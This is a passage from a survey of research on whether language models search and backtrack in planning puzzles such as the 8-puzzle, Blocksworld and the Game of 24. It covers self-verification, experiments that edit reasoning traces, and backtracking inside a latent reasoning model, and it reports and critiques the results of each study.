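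### Legal moves and loops in the 8-puzzle

Models prompted with plain AoT often lost track of the state in planning tasks, and restating the state greatly reduced these errors. Reasoning models still made them in late 2025, when Schepanowski and Ling tested four models on the 8-puzzle. The puzzle has eight numbered tiles and one gap on a 3 × 3 board, and each move slides a neighbouring tile into the gap. No position needs more than 31 moves to solve. A program checked each proposed solution move by move, and the attempt failed at the first illegal move or repeated board.

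One prompt had no exemplars, one had three CoT exemplars, and one had three AoT exemplars for the same boards. Without exemplars, GPT-5-Thinking solved about 8% of the 50 puzzles, far fewer than with CoT or AoT. GPT-5-mini also solved 8% without exemplars, but it solved fewer with them. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one puzzle in 150 attempts, and Llama 3.1 8B solved none. Gemini and Llama failed mainly by making illegal moves. When the prompt contained exemplars, GPT-5-mini often stopped before reaching a solution or returned a request for clarification.

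AoT's 8-point lead over CoT is weak evidence about backtracking, because the AoT exemplars contain none. Each exemplar lists a score for every possible move, based on how far the move would leave the tiles from their places, and then follows one of the best. One exemplar includes a plan to return to a fork if the first choice fails, but the first choice works. Another wrongly lists tile 6 as movable when the tile next to the gap is 5. The CoT exemplars also show the whole board after every move, so writing out the board was not enough to prevent illegal moves.

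Outside help with tracking the state was more effective. After a failure, GPT-5-Thinking could continue from its last legal board and was told what its error was and how long the shortest solution was. With the AoT prompt and up to three more attempts, it solved 68% of the puzzles, up from 30%. On average, the puzzles it solved took 24 minutes and 75,000 tokens, and its solutions had 49 moves when 21 would have been enough. Gemini and GPT-5-mini did as well continuing from the saved board without feedback as with it.

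In the last experiment, a program listed the legal moves and the model only had to choose one. The program then made the move and sent back the new board, for up to 50 moves. No model solved any of the puzzles. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier board in every run, Gemini in 92% of runs and Llama in 86%. GPT-5-mini reached the 50-move limit in 68% of runs. It made nearly 47 legal moves on average, but they brought the tiles only about six steps closer to their places.

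This set-up made search unusually hard. The model had to answer with one number, and it saw only the current board and the previous move. It could avoid undoing that move, but it had no record of older boards to help it detect a longer loop. A reliable planner could still have worked out a full solution from scratch at every call, so the result confirms that these models were not reliable planners. It is weaker evidence about search within one text, where the earlier states stay visible.

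### Long plans that need no search

Gemini 3 Pro did much better at keeping its moves legal in the Blocksworld tests of Bohnet and colleagues, published in April 2026. Some of its correct plans had more than 700 actions. The table compares it with LAMA, a general planning program that looks for a valid plan without guaranteeing the shortest one:

| Problem set | Problems | LAMA: valid | Gemini 3 Pro: valid | Gemini 3 Pro: shortest possible |
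|---|---|---|---|---|
| One goal block in each tower | 43 | 5 | 14 | 9 |
| Two goal blocks in each tower | 50 | 10 | 18 | 5 |
| One goal block, towers up to about 1,000 high | 48 | 2 | 13 | 13 |
| Height, width and number of goals all growing | 33 | 7 | 16 | 16 |

These counts come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives a success rate of about 58% for the first two sets, which does not match the 33% and 36% in the appendix. LAMA had only 60 seconds per problem, compared with up to 30 minutes for the planning programs in Corrêa and colleagues' tests. A second program, which guarantees shortest plans, solved almost nothing in that time.

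Outside the second set, each tower held at most one goal block, so a simple procedure gives the shortest plan. In one problem, block b3 has to go on top of b16. Seven blocks cover b3 and three cover b16. All ten have to move, at two actions each, and moving b3 takes two more, so the shortest plan has 22 actions. The solver never has to choose between promising paths and never reaches a dead end. LAMA has to find such a procedure by searching, whereas a model may have learned it in training or may derive it from the rules.

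This procedure is less efficient when one tower contains two goal blocks. According to Bohnet and colleagues' cost formula, the best plan moves the upper goal block straight onto the new tower, which saves two actions compared with putting it on the table first. Gemini found valid plans about as often as before, but only 5 of 18 were as short as possible, compared with 9 of 14 when each tower had one goal block. Most of the others were 20 to 35% too long, with 2.5 to 5 extra actions per tower, so putting the upper goal block on the table explains only part of the excess. Bohnet and colleagues conclude that the model fell back on a less efficient clearing method.

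The amount of reasoning also fits a fixed procedure. Successful plans took about 47 thinking tokens per action, whatever their length, whereas a search through multiplying branches would need more per action as problems grew. Bohnet and colleagues favour the explanation that the model simulates an algorithm step by step, but they could read only summaries of its reasoning, so they can't rule out some search. Gemini also solved many of the problems after they had been rewritten as abstract graph puzzles, which suggests that it didn't depend on words such as "stack", though the same procedure works on the graphs.

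Gemini 3 Pro therefore passes the first test far more convincingly than the models in the 8-puzzle study, although there is no equally simple way to find a short solution to a sliding-tile puzzle. Gemini's plans give almost no evidence of whether it passes the other four tests.

### Missed branches and repeated states

Lu and colleagues checked how six reasoning models move between states by telling them to write their steps in a fixed notation that a program could read. Some models skipped branches, returned to the wrong state or used an outdated one. With the numbers 12, 13, 2 and 8, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 = 19 at least three times but still finished with the correct 8 × (13 − 12 + 2) = 24. QwQ-32B repeated the same short loop 90 times and ran out of tokens.

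These are selected examples, and Lu and colleagues don't report how often each error occurred. Their main measurement comes from a task where the model must list every distinct ordering of a set of items, a few of them identical. All six models missed a growing share of the orderings as the number of possibilities rose, and the smaller models did so earlier. This is good evidence that the models don't cover every possibility, but it is a harsh standard for puzzles that need only one solution.

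Lu and colleagues explain why such gaps may stay hidden on easy problems. Suppose a solver has a chance q of exploring the branch it needs at each level of a tree. If the tree has d levels and m solutions, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m

With q = 0.95 and one solution, the formula gives 81% at 5 levels and 38% at 20. With ten solutions, it gives over 99% at 20 levels, 57% at 50 and 6% at 100. The formula treats the solutions as independent, although solutions in a real tree often share branches. It still shows why the Game of 24, with three steps and often several solutions, is a poor test for unsystematic search.

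Two studies rebuild the search tree from free-form text. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) records whether each step creates, verifies, prunes or revisits a state, then links each failure to the state before it. *TsuGO* (2026) does something similar for problems from the board game Go and counts a jump to a previously visited first move as backtracking. Such trees are more informative than counts of words like "wait", but a return to an old candidate can be useful or repetitive. For closed models, the trees cover only what the developer's summary includes.

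On the second test, Blocksworld results show fairly clearly that prompted models do not reliably return to earlier states unless the text restates the state. The reasoning models of 2025 sometimes failed both the second and third tests, but nobody appears to have repeated Lu and colleagues' measurements on the leading models of late 2026.

### The AoT node count

In the AoT paper, Sel and colleagues counted the nodes, or states, visited in the Game of 24 and found that GPT-4 generally visited fewer than a depth-first search did. They conclude that the model does more than imitate the algorithm in the examples in its prompt, because it adds its own heuristics about which moves are promising.

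The program is a weak baseline because it chooses among branches by a uniform rule. Of the 14 first operations on 8 6 4 4 that avoid negatives and fractions, only three (8 − 6, 8 + 4 and 6 − 4) can lead to 24. A program that tries the 14 in random order needs (14 + 1)/(3 + 1) = 3.75 tries on average to reach one of them. Even a weak preference for those three would lower that average.

The length of the exemplars also affects the count, as the short and long versions of the AoT prompt showed, and the token limit cuts off GPT-4's longest searches. If the comparison includes only puzzles that GPT-4 solved, those with quickly found solutions would lower its count further.

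However, imitating short searches can't explain the accuracy. The exemplars open two first operations on average. A solver that opened two at random on 8 6 4 4 would include a good one only 40% of the time, while GPT-4 solved 71% of a harder set of puzzles. GPT-4's first operations with CoT also seem better than random. About 40% of its CoT answers were still solvable after the first operation, compared with 21% for a random first operation on 8 6 4 4. This comparison is rough because the puzzles differ, but it fits the finding that random traces worked as well as human ones.

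Sel and colleagues' reading is therefore plausible, though the node count adds little support. A better comparison would set the same limit on the number of states for the program and the model, and give the program a simple rule, such as first trying operations that produce a factor of 24.

### Recognising dead ends and goals

GPT-4 was an unreliable judge of complete answers. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, had it check proposed solutions, then compared its verdicts with a program's. They also let it criticise and revise its own answers for up to 15 rounds. In the last row of the table, random-looking names disguise the Blocksworld actions:

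| Task | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Solved, one answer | Solved, GPT-4 checks itself | Solved, 15 samples checked by a program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 10% | 21% | 5% | 3% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 7% | 96% | 16% | 2% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 19% | 15% | 40% | 55% | 68% |
| Disguised Blocksworld | 0.5% | 97% | 4% | 0% | 9% |

The task in graph colouring is to colour each point in a network so that no linked points match. GPT-4 rejected nearly every correct colouring, so it kept replacing good answers with worse ones. Its rates of rejecting correct answers and accepting wrong ones add up to more than 1, the threshold at which checking stops helping under Yu and colleagues' theory. In Blocksworld the two rates add up to only 0.34, and self-checking raised accuracy by 15 points.

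GPT-4 seems fairly good at checking answers in the Game of 24, but correct answers are so rare that most of those it accepts would be wrong. If 5% of guesses are correct, it would accept about 4 correct and 10 wrong guesses out of every 100, so only 29% of those it accepted would be right. With independent guesses, 15 rounds should solve at most about 26% of the puzzles. The actual rate was 3%, which suggests that the revisions made the results worse, perhaps because the critiques contained errors. Resampling from the original prompt and checking with a program worked about as well as giving GPT-4 detailed, correct feedback.

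AoT makes this kind of judgement easier. To check a complete expression such as (8 − 6 + 4) × 4, a checker has to redo the whole calculation, but an AoT trace already contains the final results, so the model only has to spot 24 among them. Prompted GPT-4 rarely kept searching after it had found a solution, so it passes the goal half of the fourth test in this game. Whether it passes the dead-end half is less certain, because the published error counts don't include how often it dropped a state that could still have led to 24.

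Reasoning models often continue after they have an answer. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, studied three open models with 32 billion parameters on mathematics, science and general knowledge. In 84 to 89% of the traces, the model proposed only one distinct answer but stated it five to nine times on average. At least half of the time, words such as "Wait" or "But" followed an answer that wasn't yet final. Most of this apparent backtracking led back to the same answer, so it was closer to repeated checking than to a search among alternatives. Cheng and colleagues looked only at what followed a complete answer, but a model may search before it first proposes one.

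### Changing the trace to see if the answer changes

The fifth test needs an experiment, because correlations between backtracking and accuracy are hard to interpret. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) found that early, isolated backtracks often accompany correct answers, while late clusters of backtracks often accompany wrong ones. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) found fewer but longer backtracks in correct traces. Late backtracking may cause errors, but a model that has already gone wrong may also backtrack more.

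Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, controlled for question difficulty and then edited the traces. They collected 16 traces per question from each of ten reasoning models and had another model mark the steps in abandoned branches. For all ten models, in both mathematics and science, traces with a larger share of abandoned steps were more often wrong than other traces for the same question.

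Researchers generated 64 traces per question and picked the one with the smallest share of abandoned steps, which raised accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition by up to 10%. They count this as causal evidence, but the method would work just as well if abandoned steps were only a symptom of a bad trace. Their editing experiment provides stronger causal evidence. When they removed a failed branch from traces that had ended in a wrong answer, accuracy rose substantially.

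The later steps therefore depend on the earlier ones, as the fifth test requires, but not in the way a search program's do. Deleting a dead end from a search program's records won't improve its later choices, and may make it waste time exploring the dead end again. In these models, an abandoned branch seems to make later steps more likely to repeat the same mistake. The experiment covered only traces that had gone wrong, where the failed branches were probably more misleading than usual. It still weakens one argument for AoT, that failed attempts help because they stay in the text.

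Cheng and colleagues changed the amount of backtracking without editing any text. They asked the models to rate their confidence in each proposed answer, then found a direction in the models' internal activity that separates high ratings from low ones. Pushing the activity in that direction after an answer in the middle of a trace shortened the trace by about 1,300 tokens and removed about four restatements. Pushing it the other way added about 2,500 tokens. Accuracy changed little, which means that much of the checking after an answer did not affect the result.

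Nobody appears to have run such an experiment on AoT prompts. The final expression depends on the successful path, because the model copies its steps from there, but it is unknown whether the failed branches influence which path the model chooses. Researchers could test this by deleting the branch under 8 × 6 = 48 from a half-finished trace, or replacing it with a branch from another puzzle, and letting the model continue. If the model uses failed branches as a record of what to avoid, it should then try 8 × 6 again more often.

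### Backtracking without words

A model may also revise its answer without writing anything down. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied a 3.5-billion-parameter model that passes its internal state through the same layers repeatedly before it produces a word. The model's design let them read off an answer after every pass, so they tracked each option's probability over 30 passes on 260 four-choice questions.

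In 32% of cases, one option led for at least three passes before another overtook it and stayed ahead. The abandoned option was usually the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question. For a question about what starfish are, "fish" led at first, then "echinoderm" overtook it. The new choice was correct in 52% of these cases, which was 34% higher than the accuracy in cases without a switch. If that is a relative increase, accuracy without a switch was about 39%.

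Cui and Ye use "search" and "backtracking" to describe a change in which of four given options the model favours. Both terms mean much more in the Game of 24, because here the model doesn't build new states or return to an earlier one. Early passes may favour a superficial match that later passes correct. The experiment didn't prevent the switches, so it can't show that switching caused the higher accuracy. The process does respond to difficulty, since the model took 54% more passes to settle on an answer when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated.

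Ordinary language models don't loop through their layers in this way, but they also do much of their computation without writing it down. A model can therefore compare several possible first steps internally before writing a direct chain of thought, or write a trace full of backtracking when its answer is already determined.
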